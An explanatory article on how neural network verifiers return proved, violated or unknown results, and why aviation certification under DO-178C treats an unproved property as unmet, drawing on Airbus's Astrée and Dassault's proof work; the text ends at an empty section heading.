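# Why an inconclusive verifier result counts as a failure in safety-critical certification

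## The three answers a neural network verifier can give

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated region. Engineers want such proofs for networks whose mistakes could hurt people, such as one that advises pilots on how to avoid a collision. Testing alone cannot provide this proof. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the input space is effectively infinite, so nobody can test every input, and a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on an input outside it.

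A neural network verifier can prove that a property holds, find an input that violates it, or stop without deciding. If an aircraft certifier accepts only components that come with a proof, it rejects a network with an undecided property just as it rejects one with a known fault. A stronger verifier, which decides more cases, would therefore seem to save some good designs from rejection without keeping any more bad ones out of service. Whether it does depends on many details, starting with what the three answers mean.

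### A network, a region and a property

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Each of its layers multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights to fit example data, so nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Most verification research concerns networks whose nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one such unit together with the weighted sum that feeds it.

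A region is a set of inputs, usually a box that sets a lowest and highest value for each input number. A property is a precise condition on the outputs for all inputs in the region. For a collision-avoidance network, the region might be every situation with another aircraft close by on the left, and the property might be "never advise a left turn here". Liu and colleagues write the claim as an implication: if x is in the input set X, then the network's output f(x) is in the output set Y. Researchers have most often studied local robustness, where X contains every image within a small distance of a given image and Y contains every output that ranks the original label first.

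A very small network is enough to show how verifiers succeed and fail. It has one input, two neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

When x is positive, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs zero. When x is negative, the first outputs zero and the second outputs −x. The network therefore computes the absolute value of x, and its largest output is 1, at both ends of the range. Three properties one might want to prove about it are y ≤ 2.5, y ≤ 1.5 and y ≤ 0.5. The first two are true, and the third is false because x = 1 gives y = 1. A graph is enough to check these properties here, but a network with hundreds of inputs and thousands of neurons can't be graphed.

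### Proved, violated, unknown

"Proved" means that the verifier has established that the property holds for every input in the region. "Violated" means that it has found a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the property. "Unknown" means that it has done neither.

The labels vary from author to author. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) write the three answers as 1, −1 and 0 in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. Many tools instead check whether a counterexample exists, so "unsatisfiable" means the property holds and "satisfiable" means it is violated.

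A verifier can end in "unknown" for different reasons. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) sorts inconclusive results into timeouts, exhausted memory, errors and "unknown" verdicts. It traces them to two causes, which are that the computer ran out of resources or that the tool met something it does not support, such as a particular mathematical function. The distinction hardly matters to the user. In the annual competition for these tools, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout, runtime error or "unknown" scores zero.

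When a verifier answers "unknown", the property may be true or false. If it is true, the answer is a false alarm, because the verifier has failed to approve a network that satisfies the property. *FAME* (2026) describes this as a "don't know" state, in which the claim holds but the verifier's estimates are too loose to show it. Some tools can also raise a false alarm by wrongly reporting "violated". These tools compute a set that contains all the network's outputs but may contain others too. If part of that set falls outside the limit, the tool may report "violated" even though, as Liu and colleagues note, the real outputs may all be within the limit. The competition guards against this by requiring a tool that claims a violation to submit an input that causes it. The organisers then run the network on that input and check whether the property fails.

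A verifier is sound if its "proved" is always true. Soundness puts no limit on how often it may answer "unknown", and a program that gave that answer to every question would be perfectly sound. (Real tools also have to cope with the rounding of numbers inside a computer, which can undermine soundness in practice.)

### Bound propagation

The quickest way to attempt a proof is bound propagation, which passes ranges or linear bounds through the network layer by layer. The simplest version, interval analysis, replaces every number in the calculation with a range and every operation on numbers with an operation on ranges. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) give the rules for each operation in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. The calculation for the example network is as follows.

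1. The input x lies in [−1, 1], and therefore −x lies in [−1, 1] too.
2. ReLU turns each of these ranges into [0, 1].
3. Addition adds the two lower ends and the two upper ends, so y lies in [0, 2].

The method is sound because each range contains every value that can occur at that point. It has proved y ≤ 2.5, because the range for y goes no higher than 2. It cannot prove y ≤ 1.5, because the ranges allow y to be 1.8. It cannot refute that limit either, because they also allow y to be 0.3 for every input. For the same reasons, it can neither prove nor refute y ≤ 0.5.

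*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) states the general test using a margin that is negative exactly when the property fails. For a limit c, the margin is c − y. If the lower bound on the margin is at least zero, the property holds everywhere in the region. If the upper bound is below zero, it fails everywhere. If zero falls between them, the bounds are inconclusive. The three limits give margin bounds of [0.5, 2.5], [−0.5, 1.5] and [−1.5, 0.5], so the method proves the first property and returns "unknown" for the other two, although one of them is true and the other is false.

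Interval analysis gets 2 by adding the maximum outputs of the two neurons, which never occur together. The first neuron outputs 1 only when x = 1, and the second outputs 1 only when x = −1. The analysis misses this because it keeps a separate range for each neuron and does not record that both depend on the same x. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) calls this source of looseness the "dependency problem".

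A designer cannot entirely avoid the trouble by computing the same function with different weights. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) recounts a theorem that no ReLU network that computes the absolute value gets exact interval bounds on every input range. Mirman and colleagues also proved that for any network classifying just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

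A better method can do what a rewritten network cannot. Linear bound propagation keeps track of straight lines in place of bare ranges. Suppose the input v of a ReLU can lie anywhere from l to u, with l negative and u positive. Over that range the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its two end points, which gives

ReLU(v) ≤ (v − l) · u / (u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1 the right-hand side becomes (v + 1)/2. The first neuron has v = x and the second has v = −x, so

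ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Neither bound is tight in the middle. At x = 0 each allows a value of 0.5 where the neuron outputs zero. But when the two are added, the x cancels:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

This is the true maximum, and it proves y ≤ 1.5. The answer has changed from "unknown" to "proved", although the network, the region and the property are the same. An "unknown" result therefore depends on the method as well as the network, so it does not measure how safe the network is.

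The false limit y ≤ 0.5 stays unknown under linear bounds because the upper bound of 1 is too high to prove it and the lower bound of 0 is too low to refute it. This is typical of methods that only compute bounds over a whole region. They can refute a property that fails at every input in the region, but they can never decide one that fails at only some.

Linear bounds can also fail to prove true properties. Baader and colleagues show that these bounds can be exact for convex functions of one input, such as the absolute value, if the network is designed suitably. But even the tightest method that treats neurons one at a time can't give exact bounds for any finite ReLU network that computes the larger of its two inputs.

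Treating neurons in groups reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) construct a small network whose true minimum output is 1. Even the most precise method that handles all the neurons in a layer jointly, one layer at a time, can prove only that the output is at least 0. A verifier using this method would therefore return "unknown" for the true property "the output is at least 0.5". They also prove that the gap between the true minimum and the guaranteed bound can be arbitrarily large for other networks.

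### Branch-and-bound

A verifier can resolve an undecided case by splitting it into smaller ones. Branch-and-bound computes bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove or disprove the property. Otherwise it splits the region, computes new bounds for each part, drops the parts where the property holds, and splits again wherever the bounds are still inconclusive. If no parts remain, it has proved the property.

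Splitting works because bounds tighten as regions shrink. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that the bounds it considers become exact once the region is a single point. In the example network, the upper bound becomes exact earlier, once the range lies entirely on one side of zero. On a range from −a to b, with a and b positive, interval analysis gives an upper bound of a + b, while the true maximum is the larger of a and b. The bound is therefore too high by the smaller of the two.

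We can split the range at x = 0. On the right half, from 0 to 1, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so interval analysis gives y between 0 and 1. By symmetry, the left half has the same bounds. Both upper bounds are below 1.5, so plain interval analysis proves y ≤ 1.5 after one split.

The same cut also lets the verifier disprove the false limit. On the right half, the network is the line y = x, which is highest at x = 1. Running the network on x = 1 gives y = 1, which is more than 0.5, so the answer is "violated". A search that tried x = 1 at the start would have found this counterexample without any splitting, which is why practical tools search for counterexamples as well as compute bounds. The algorithm of De Palma and colleagues looks for a counterexample in every part before it computes bounds there.

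The basic procedure that Boetius and colleagues set out has no such search and gets there by splitting alone. It halves each undecided part, takes the parts in the order in which they arose, and answers "violated" when it reaches a part where every input breaks the property. For y ≤ 0.5 it runs like this:

| Step | Part of the input range | Interval bounds on y | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | undecided, split |
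| 2 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | undecided, split |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | undecided, split |
| 4 | −1 to −0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | undecided, split |
| 5 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | limit holds, drop |
| 6 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | limit holds, drop |
| 7 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | undecided, split |
| 8 | −1 to −0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | every input breaks the limit: "violated" |

For networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, dividing the input region is often impractical, so verifiers split on neurons instead. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls a neuron unstable when the bounds don't determine whether its ReLU will pass the input along or output zero. The verifier treats these two possibilities as separate cases, and the neuron is linear in each.

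*Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that fixing one neuron may not tighten the bounds if the method bounds every neuron independently. In the example, fixing the first neuron as active implies x ≥ 0. If the verifier does not apply that constraint to the second neuron, the second neuron's range is still [0, 1] and the upper bound on y is still 2. If it applies x ≥ 0 to both neurons, the second neuron's output must be zero and the upper bound on y falls to 1. Modern tools have extensive machinery for carrying such constraints through the network. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, does this by combining linear bounds with branch-and-bound.

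Splitting the region preserves soundness. The parts together cover the whole region, so if the bounding method is sound on each part, the combined "proved" result is sound too, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) observes.

### What "complete" means

Branch-and-bound is the standard way to build a complete verifier, but authors define "complete" differently. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses the same two-part definition as Liu and colleagues, in which a complete verifier never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property is violated. De Palma and colleagues require only that it never return "unknown". That is enough because, in their scheme, a "violated" result comes with a counterexample by definition. Boetius and colleagues include the requirement that counterexamples be genuine in their definition of soundness, and call a verifier complete if it produces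 a proof or a counterexample in finite time.

The definition of either soundness or completeness must require that reported violations be genuine. If we relabeled every "unknown" answer from the interval method as "violated", the new program would still be sound in the narrow sense, because its "proved" answers would be the same. It would also be complete under a definition that only barred "unknown", even though it would report the true limit y ≤ 1.5 as violated.

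In another usage, a verifier is complete if it answers "proved" for every true property. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) define completeness this way in *No Soundness in the Real World* and accept the odd consequence that a search for counterexamples is complete as long as it answers "true" whenever it finds none. Such a search might try x = 0 and x = 0.25 on the example network, find no violation, and declare y ≤ 0.5 to be true. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, similarly equate completeness with the absence of false alarms, and add that a complete verifier in this sense may miss violations.

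The stricter notion of completeness is the useful one for certification. Given enough time, a complete verifier decides every case without returning "unknown", and it returns "violated" only when some input breaks the property. Completeness is useful only together with soundness, because a program that always returns "proved" would never return "unknown" or raise a false alarm, but it would approve any network, including unsafe ones.

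### Why a complete method still answers "unknown"

The time needed can be very long. Each unstable neuron has two cases, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations to rule out. The example network has four combinations, two of which can occur only at x = 0 or not at all. A network with fifty unstable neurons has up to about 10¹⁵. Good bounds let a verifier discard most combinations many at a time, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree that grows exponentially, which verifiers prune with heuristics.

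Users therefore set a time limit. De Palma and colleagues give two versions of the algorithm, one without a limit and one with. The second checks the clock before each split and returns 0, the code for "inconclusive", if time has run out. Some implementations instead cap the number of parts, which can also leave an algorithm that is complete in theory without an answer. In the example, proving y ≤ 1.5 with intervals takes three parts (the whole range and its two halves). With a cap of two, the verifier stops with one half unexamined and returns "unknown" for a true property. Refuting y ≤ 0.5 by splitting alone takes eight parts, so with a cap of seven the result is also "unknown".

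According to Meng and colleagues, a verifier usually has to give up soundness, completeness or finishing in a reasonable time. Early verifiers gave up speed, which was tolerable for small networks. A time limit keeps the run short but sacrifices some completeness, and how much depends on the algorithm and the limit. On a set of collision-avoidance networks, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) reports that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, settled 79.26% of the properties within two hours each, while a newer branch-and-bound method settled 98.40% within one hour each. Competition organisers make the time limit part of the problem. Ladner and colleagues define an instance as a property, a network and a timeout, so the same network and property with a longer timeout make a different instance, which may have a different answer.

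## Why certification treats an unproved property as unmet

In civil aviation, the burden of proof lies with the applicant, the company seeking approval for an aircraft or a piece of equipment. The applicant must show that the software meets each of its requirements, and the certification authority does not have to prove a violation. If a verifier runs out of time on a property and returns "unknown", that result is not evidence that the property holds, so it earns no more credit than a counterexample would.

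A counterexample is a known fault that the engineers have to remove, whereas an "unknown" is a gap in the evidence that they may be able to fill with a better analysis, a test or a written argument. The authority treats the requirement as unmet only until they fill that gap.

### The burden of proof in DO-178C

DO-178C is the standard for airborne software. The American and European standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE issued it in late 2011 to replace DO-178B of 1992. It lists objectives, and the applicant supplies evidence for each, but it does not prescribe how to develop the software. The number of objectives depends on the consequences of a software failure. In *Formal Methods in Aerospace*, Wiels pairs the strictest level, A, with catastrophic failures, for which the target probability is 10⁻⁹ (per hour of flight), and the loosest, E, with failures that have no effect on safety.

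*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) reports that verification can cost up to seven times as much as the rest of a project's development. It also notes that in the two decades after 1992, no death was attributed to airborne software that implemented its requirements wrongly. Most of the evidence used to certify software in that period came from tests and reviews, so proof is not the only kind of evidence that can work.

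The burden of proof falls on the applicant for practical reasons. A requirement such as "the program is never in error state E1" covers more situations than anyone can test, so an authority that had to find a failing one would have the same problem as a tester. Brown, Delseny and colleagues (2010) point out in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* that a finite set of test cases cannot in general verify a requirement that contains "always" or "never". Also, if software passed unless somebody showed that it violated a requirement, an applicant would do best with the weakest verifier available, because a verifier that answers "unknown" to every question never finds a violation.

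The strictest form of this burden is the accept-only-if-proved rule: engineers use a component, or a region of its inputs, only where a verifier has proved the property. DO-178C also accepts evidence other than proof. Wiels describes certification as a negotiation between the company and the authorities throughout each aircraft's development. An applicant who cannot prove a property can therefore propose another way to show it.

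### Soundness is required, completeness is not

DO-178B mentioned formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include verifiers, only briefly and as a possible alternative to the usual methods. Its revision added a supplement on them, DO-333. NASA's *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* explains that the supplement lets applicants get certification credit for a formal method without first justifying it as an alternative.

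Brown and colleagues, who belonged to the committee behind the revision, described the supplement while it was still a draft. A formal method, in their account, is a formal analysis of a formal model. The model is a description with a precise mathematical meaning, and program code can serve as one. The analysis counts as formal only if it is sound, which they define as a method that "never asserts a property to be true when it may not be true". An applicant who relies on such an analysis has three obligations:

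1. to check that every notation has a precise, mathematically defined syntax and meaning;
2. to justify the soundness of each analysis method;
3. to describe and justify every assumption, such as the range of values that a sensor can send.

This list does not include completeness of the method. Brown and colleagues accept that a model checker, a tool that explores every behaviour of a model, may be unable to decide a property when the model is too complex, and that engineers may find some proofs impossible to construct even with a theorem prover. Neither limitation disqualifies the method. In their account, "completeness" refers to the set of requirements, which must specify the output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output. A verifier that never returns "unknown" would not help meet that objective.

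Requiring complete methods would have left avionics engineers with almost no automatic tools. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* (Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, 2010) explains why. Questions about program behaviour are undecidable in general, so any automatic analyser will, on infinitely many programs, give a wrong answer, give no answer or never stop. An analyser that is sound and always finishes will therefore sometimes be inconclusive. ReLU networks are easier to verify in principle, because they have no loops and only finitely many linear pieces.

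In discussing extraneous code, which is code that corresponds to no requirement, Moy and colleagues write that "DO-178C doesn't allow unsound tools." They argue that any formal tool for finding such code would either raise too many false alarms to be useful or miss some of the code. DO-333 therefore leaves this task to human review or non-formal analysis.

The remark sounds stricter out of context than it is. Testing is also unsound, but it remains compulsory because no formal analysis can replace tests that run the software on its real hardware. Engineers cannot claim formal-proof credit for an unsound tool, but they may still use it to find bugs.

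Airbus drew up criteria of its own for formal methods, and Wiels lists five:

- soundness;
- cost savings;
- the ability to analyse programs without altering them;
- usability by normal engineers on normal machines;
- a fit with the DO-178B process.

This list doesn't include completeness either. But a tool still needs much of it to meet the demand for cost savings, because somebody has to spend time on every property the tool leaves undecided.

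Industry was slow to use the supplement. NASA commissioned worked examples, and Cofer and Miller applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system in *DO-333 Case Studies*. But Moy (2017) reported in *Formal program verification in avionics certification* that, five years after DO-333 was adopted, no avionics certification project had yet acknowledged using it. He blamed the lack of consensus on how to apply it. The best-documented industrial experience is older and comes from companies that made their own arrangements under DO-178B.

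### What engineers do after an "unknown"

Suppose the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) must satisfy y ≤ 1.5 for x between −1 and 1, and interval analysis has returned "unknown". The engineers can prove the requirement by splitting the input range at zero and repeating the analysis on each half, or by switching to a more precise method such as linear bounds.

The engineers can also run tests, none of which will produce an output above 1. They can give reviewers a written argument that the two neurons are never active together, so the output is the absolute value of x and cannot exceed 1. Or they can redesign the component, for instance by adding a limiter that cuts off any output above 1.5. If all of this fails or costs too much, they can reject the network and use a fallback instead, such as a lookup table or a human.

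These remedies do not produce equally strong evidence. A refined analysis and a more precise method both end in a proof. A written justification is only as reliable as the people who check it. Tests support a claim about all inputs but do not prove it, and a redesigned component must be verified again. DO-333 itself specifies one such fallback. Brown and colleagues explain that an applicant who cannot demonstrate that the set of requirements is complete must return to structural coverage analysis, which measures how thoroughly tests have exercised the code.

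The choice depends largely on how many properties are undecided. An engineer can think hard about one, but with several hundred, the effort each requires starts to limit what is feasible. Airbus has described in detail how it dealt with that many.

### Astrée at Airbus

The program Astrée tries to prove that software written in C can never commit a run-time error, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array or computing a number too large to store. A team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began work on it in November 2001. It uses abstract interpretation, a general theory that also covers the interval analysis of networks. For each point in the program, Astrée computes a set that includes every value the variables can take there. If no value in the set could cause an error, the operation is safe. Otherwise Astrée raises an alarm, which may be false because the set can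 include values that never occur. Astrée is therefore sound but incomplete, and its alarms correspond to a network verifier's "unknown" result.

Analysers of this sort were known for raising too many false alarms. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* puts the typical rate for general-purpose tools at 10 to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations.

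The first target was a control program of 132,000 lines with about 10,000 global variables. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, explain that they chose it because it had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume every alarm was false. The analyser they started with raised 1,200 alarms. They traced a sample of these to where the analysis had lost precision and added whatever was missing. One addition records limits on the sum and difference of two variables, the kind of link that interval analysis loses in the example network. Another handles the digital filters common in control software. A single improvement typically removed dozens of alarms and sometimes hundreds. In the end 11 remained, and only 3 on some versions of the program.

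According to the École Normale Supérieure, by November 2003 Astrée had automatically proved the absence of run-time errors in the Airbus A340's primary flight control software, analyzing its 132,000 lines in 1 hour 20 minutes on a PC. Its developers then adapted the tool to the A380, and Airbus applied it to that aircraft's flight control software at the end of 2004, a few months before the first flight.

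Two Airbus engineers later described the work from the user's side, on a control program of about 200,000 lines. The accounts are Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (2007), and Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée: from Research to Industry* (2007). Each full run took about six hours, and the number of alarms fell as follows:

| Stage | Alarms left |
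|---|---|
| First run | 467 |
| After the tool's developers supplied a new option | 327 |
| After the user had one routine analysed case by case | 11 |
| After work on the remaining alarms | 0 |

The first reduction needed help from Astrée's developers. A routine called SYNC received values between about −5,000 and 6,700, and Astrée calculated that its output could reach 1.4 million. After a second copy of the routine processed that output, the calculated range covered every number the format can hold, and Astrée raised alarms wherever the program used the result. No setting available to the user made any difference. The developers found that Astrée was widening too often, which means deliberately jumping to a larger range so that the analysis of a loop finishes. They delivered a version with an option to widen less often, and the alarms connected with SYNC disappeared.

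An Airbus engineer achieved the second reduction alone. It involved another routine, used throughout the program, that looks up values in a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. In the table the engineer examined, neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1, so division by zero was impossible. Astrée did not track which entries were neighbours, so it allowed for a difference of zero. The engineer added directives that made it analyse each table position separately, much as a network verifier splits an undecided region into parts. This removed every alarm inside the routine and many others that depended on its results.

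At least two of the last eleven alarms were genuine. One was for a constant too large for its variable, a case where the C standard leaves the result to the compiler. The other was for a possible division by zero. The code checks that two hardware readings are large enough and then divides by their sum, but Astrée treats such readings as able to change at any moment, including between the check and the division.

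In *Astrée: Proving the Absence of Runtime Errors* (2010), Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues describe all 467 alarms as false, but the engineers who examined the alarms are a more reliable source. Two real faults would have been far harder to find by hand among 467 alarms than among eleven, which complicates the argument that a more decisive verifier adds no safety.

### Why the count had to reach zero

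An open alarm in Astrée casts doubt on more than the operation it points to. Suppose X is a whole number between 0 and 10 and the program computes 1/X twice in a row. Astrée raises an alarm only at the first division. It assumes the program stops there if X is zero, so it treats X as between 1 and 10 from then on. The lack of a second alarm therefore means that the second division is safe if the first one is.

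Memory errors make this more serious. Delmas and Souyris give the example of a program that writes to position i of a four-element array, where i can be anything from 0 to 10, and later divides by another variable, x, which was set to 1. Astrée raises an alarm about the write but not about the division, even though a write past the end of the array can overwrite x with zero and make the division fail.

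Astrée thus proves that a C program has no run-time errors if none of the alarms is a real error. While even one alarm remains open, the absence of run-time errors is unproved for the whole program. A neural network, however, can be partly proved. If a verifier has proved a property on the left half of the input range, that proof holds whatever the result on the right half.

Engineers could in principle complete the proof by showing by hand that every alarm is false. Delmas and Souyris allow this as a last resort, for alarms that no finer analysis removes, but they would rather avoid it because the work is slow and people make mistakes. The engineer has to trace the calculation backwards from the suspect operation until the cause appears. Each alarm closed by hand also makes the final claim depend a little more on human reasoning, which the proof was meant to replace.

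Airbus set the target of zero itself, and no clause in DO-178B requires it. Moy and colleagues note that Airbus does not treat run-time error analysis as an alternative to testing. With the authorities' agreement, it did replace some tests on the A380, A350 and A400M with another technique, unit proof. The Astrée work therefore shows how a careful company treats undecided results in its own proofs, but it is not an example of an authority refusing software because of one.

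### What the alarms cost

Neither Airbus paper gives the time needed to resolve an individual alarm. Blanchet and colleagues come closest, estimating that a 5% false alarm rate in a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years to resolve by hand. They also say that checking their main program one operation at a time would require more than 100,000 separate analyses. Five percent of 100,000 is 5,000 alarms. If "several" means three, and a person-year is 1,600 hours, each alarm would take about an hour.

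This is a rough figure, and the true time per alarm must vary a great deal, since fixing one alarm sometimes removes others and some alarms need a change to the tool. At an hour each, 467 alarms would occupy one engineer for three or four months.

Airbus and its partners avoided most of that labour by investing in the analyser. According to Bertrane and colleagues, developing Astrée and fitting it to the first family of Airbus programs took three years. A second family was easier because the team could reuse much of the earlier work. Docking software for a European cargo spacecraft had only 14,000 lines, but it used a kind of rotation arithmetic that Astrée could not yet handle precisely. After Astrée's designers added support for it, the tool analysed the program in under an hour with no false alarms.

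Published accounts differ on how long such an investment lasts. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to the program may make the analyser too imprecise again, so the supplier must be ready to adapt it. Kästner and colleagues, some of whom worked for AbsInt, the company that sells Astrée, report that the settings rarely need changing as software evolves. Both may be right if most updates are small and a few introduce new kinds of calculation.

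Astrée's developers, Blanchet and colleagues, could not ask Airbus to change how it produced the code, even where a different library function would have done the same job and been easier to analyse, so they had to make all their improvements to the analysis.

### Dassault's two-stage proof

Dassault Aviation, which makes the Falcon business jets, passed undecided properties to a second kind of prover. Moy and colleagues describe the work, which began as an experiment in 2004. The software was flight control code in units of about 50,000 lines. Its designers had written a few hundred assertions into it, conditions that must hold even when the inputs are abnormal. Most simply limited the range of a variable.

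Dassault had never relied on tests for these assertions, because designing tests to see what happens when one breaks was costly and inconclusive. Engineers had justified them by hand instead. The new procedure ran in two stages:

1. An abstract interpreter pushed ranges of values through the program and proved about 85% of the assertions.
2. A deductive tool turned each remaining assertion into a logical formula, and a set of automated theorem provers proved it.

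The first stage left roughly 15% of the assertions unproved, which would have been some dozens. If the rule had been to accept only what the first tool could prove, Dassault would have had to reject or rewrite the software, even though the second stage showed that all of these assertions were true. The first stage probably proved such a high share partly because the assertions were simple, since abstract interpreters handle range limits best.

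Deductive methods raise few false alarms, but someone has to write contracts that state what each function requires of its inputs and guarantees about its output. The abstract interpreter needs no contracts but leaves more undecided. Running it first reserved the deductive tool for the cases that needed it. Network verifiers that combine fast bounds with branch-and-bound use the same approach.

Setting up the automated analysis took about a person-month, partly because an expert had to find a few extra assertions about numerically intensive library functions. Checking everything by hand also took about a person-month, so the first release saved no time. But the manual work had to be repeated for every release, while the analysis could be rerun, saving about a person-month on each later release.

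### When there are too many alarms

Airbus and Dassault had the money and the motive to settle every case. The kind of tool Kästner and colleagues describe sorts its findings into definite errors and potential ones, which may be false alarms. They write that in the past, teams elsewhere often fixed only the definite errors because there were too many potential ones to inspect. As a result, nobody could claim that the software was free of run-time errors.

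In the terms used for networks, these teams fixed "violated" results and accepted "unknown" ones. This reversed the burden of proof, perhaps unintentionally. Kästner and colleagues give no figures on how common this was, and AbsInt had a commercial interest in contrasting such tools with its own, more precise product. But the claim is believable given how many alarms teams would have had to review. At the false-alarm rates typical of general-purpose tools, a program with 100,000 operations produces 10,000 to 20,000 alarms. Reviewing them at an hour each would take one person between six and twelve years.

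A rule that counts every undecided property as unmet works only if someone enforces it or if the undecided properties are few. Otherwise, false alarms can lead people to ignore the real faults among them.

### Proofs written by AI, and components that learn

AI models can now write many of the machine-checkable proofs that conventional software needs, which has reduced the human labour involved. This work used to take experts years; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. A computer checks each proof, so users do not have to trust the model that wrote it. When a fast analyser leaves an assertion about conventional code undecided, resolving it may soon require more computing time rather than an expert.

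Neural networks fit less easily into this system because DO-178C has engineers trace code to requirements, and no one writes a trained network's individual weights to satisfy a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore published separate guidance on machine learning. The guidance treats formal methods as one possible means of showing that a trained model is stable and robust, which leaves room for other evidence where a proof is missing. EASA and the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace examined such methods in their 2023 ForMuLA report. EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE set up a joint group to write a dedicated standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

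One of the usual remedies for an inconclusive result is to explain to the authority, in a page of argument, why the property holds anyway. Whatever form the rules take, engineers can seldom do this for a large neural network. The Airbus engineer who faced alarms about a division by zero could read the code, see that the two table positions were always neighbours, and know that the alarms were false. The example network, with its two neurons, permits the same kind of reasoning, but a reviewer can find no comparable fact in the weights of a network with thousands of neurons. When a verifier returns "unknown" for such a network, engineers can still look for a more precise method, run more tests, retrain the network or restrict it to the regions where they have a proof.

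## The argument that completeness adds no safety

Suppose a certifier accepts a component only if a sound verifier has proved the property. If the verifier often answers "unknown", the certifier will reject some good components but never accept a bad one. A complete verifier would let the certifier accept those good components, but it can't reduce the number of bad ones accepted, which is already zero. On this argument, completeness saves the applicant money but doesn't make the aircraft safer.

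### The set argument

Let S be the set of candidate components that satisfy the property. A sound incomplete verifier proves some of them. Call that set P. Since every "proved" is true, P contains nothing from outside S:

P ⊆ S.

An ideal complete verifier decides every case correctly, so it proves the property for exactly the components in S. Under the accept-only-if-proved rule, the certifier accepts P with the incomplete verifier and S with the complete one. Neither set contains a component that violates the property. The only difference is that S also includes the components that satisfy the property but that the incomplete verifier leaves undecided.

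*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for image classifiers. For each image, l* is the largest lead that any wrong label can gain over the right one when an attacker alters the pixels within a fixed limit. The classifier is robust on that image if l* is negative, because no wrong label can then catch up. An incomplete verifier can't compute l* exactly, so it computes an upper bound L and certifies the image if L is negative. It can't certify an image wrongly, because L is never smaller than l*, so l* must be negative whenever L is. But it can easily reject a robust image, which happens whenever l* is negative and the bound is too loose to show it.

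The argument also covers certifiers who use several verifiers. If two verifiers are both sound, everything either one proves lies in S, so a proof from either is enough. Maleki and colleagues built a tool on this principle that tries a fast verifier first and passes only the undecided images to a slower, more precise one. In a test on handwritten digits, the slow verifier alone certified 22% of the images in 156 minutes, while the combination certified 36% in 72 minutes. The slow verifier should in principle have matched the combination, but its calculation failed to converge on some images.

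In practice, a time limit makes a complete verifier behave like an incomplete one, as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a comparison of verification methods for air-to-air collision avoidance that found no tool both complete and able to handle large problems. With a short time limit, a slow complete verifier may even prove fewer networks than a fast incomplete one. None of this affects the safety half of the argument, because a sound verifier, complete or not, never proves anything outside S.

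### The four premises

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Every "proved" is true.
2. The certifier accepts only proved components.
3. The property and the candidate designs are the same whichever verifier the engineers use.
4. Whatever acts in place of a rejected component is no more dangerous than that component.

The argument relies on its first two premises to rule out bad components. If rounding errors lead a tool to "prove" a false property, P is no longer a subset of S. If the authority may accept an undecided component on other evidence, as DO-178C allows, it may accept a bad one that a complete verifier would have caught.

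The third premise makes the comparison fair. Engineers who know their verifier is weak may choose a smaller network or a less demanding property so that it can complete the proof, and then the two verifiers are no longer checking the same S.

Premises 1 to 3 support a conclusion about which components the certifier accepts. A conclusion about safety also needs premise 4, because when the certifier rejects a network, a lookup table or a human does its job instead. If the network would have been safer than its replacement, rejecting it makes the aircraft more dangerous.

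### A count of 100 candidates

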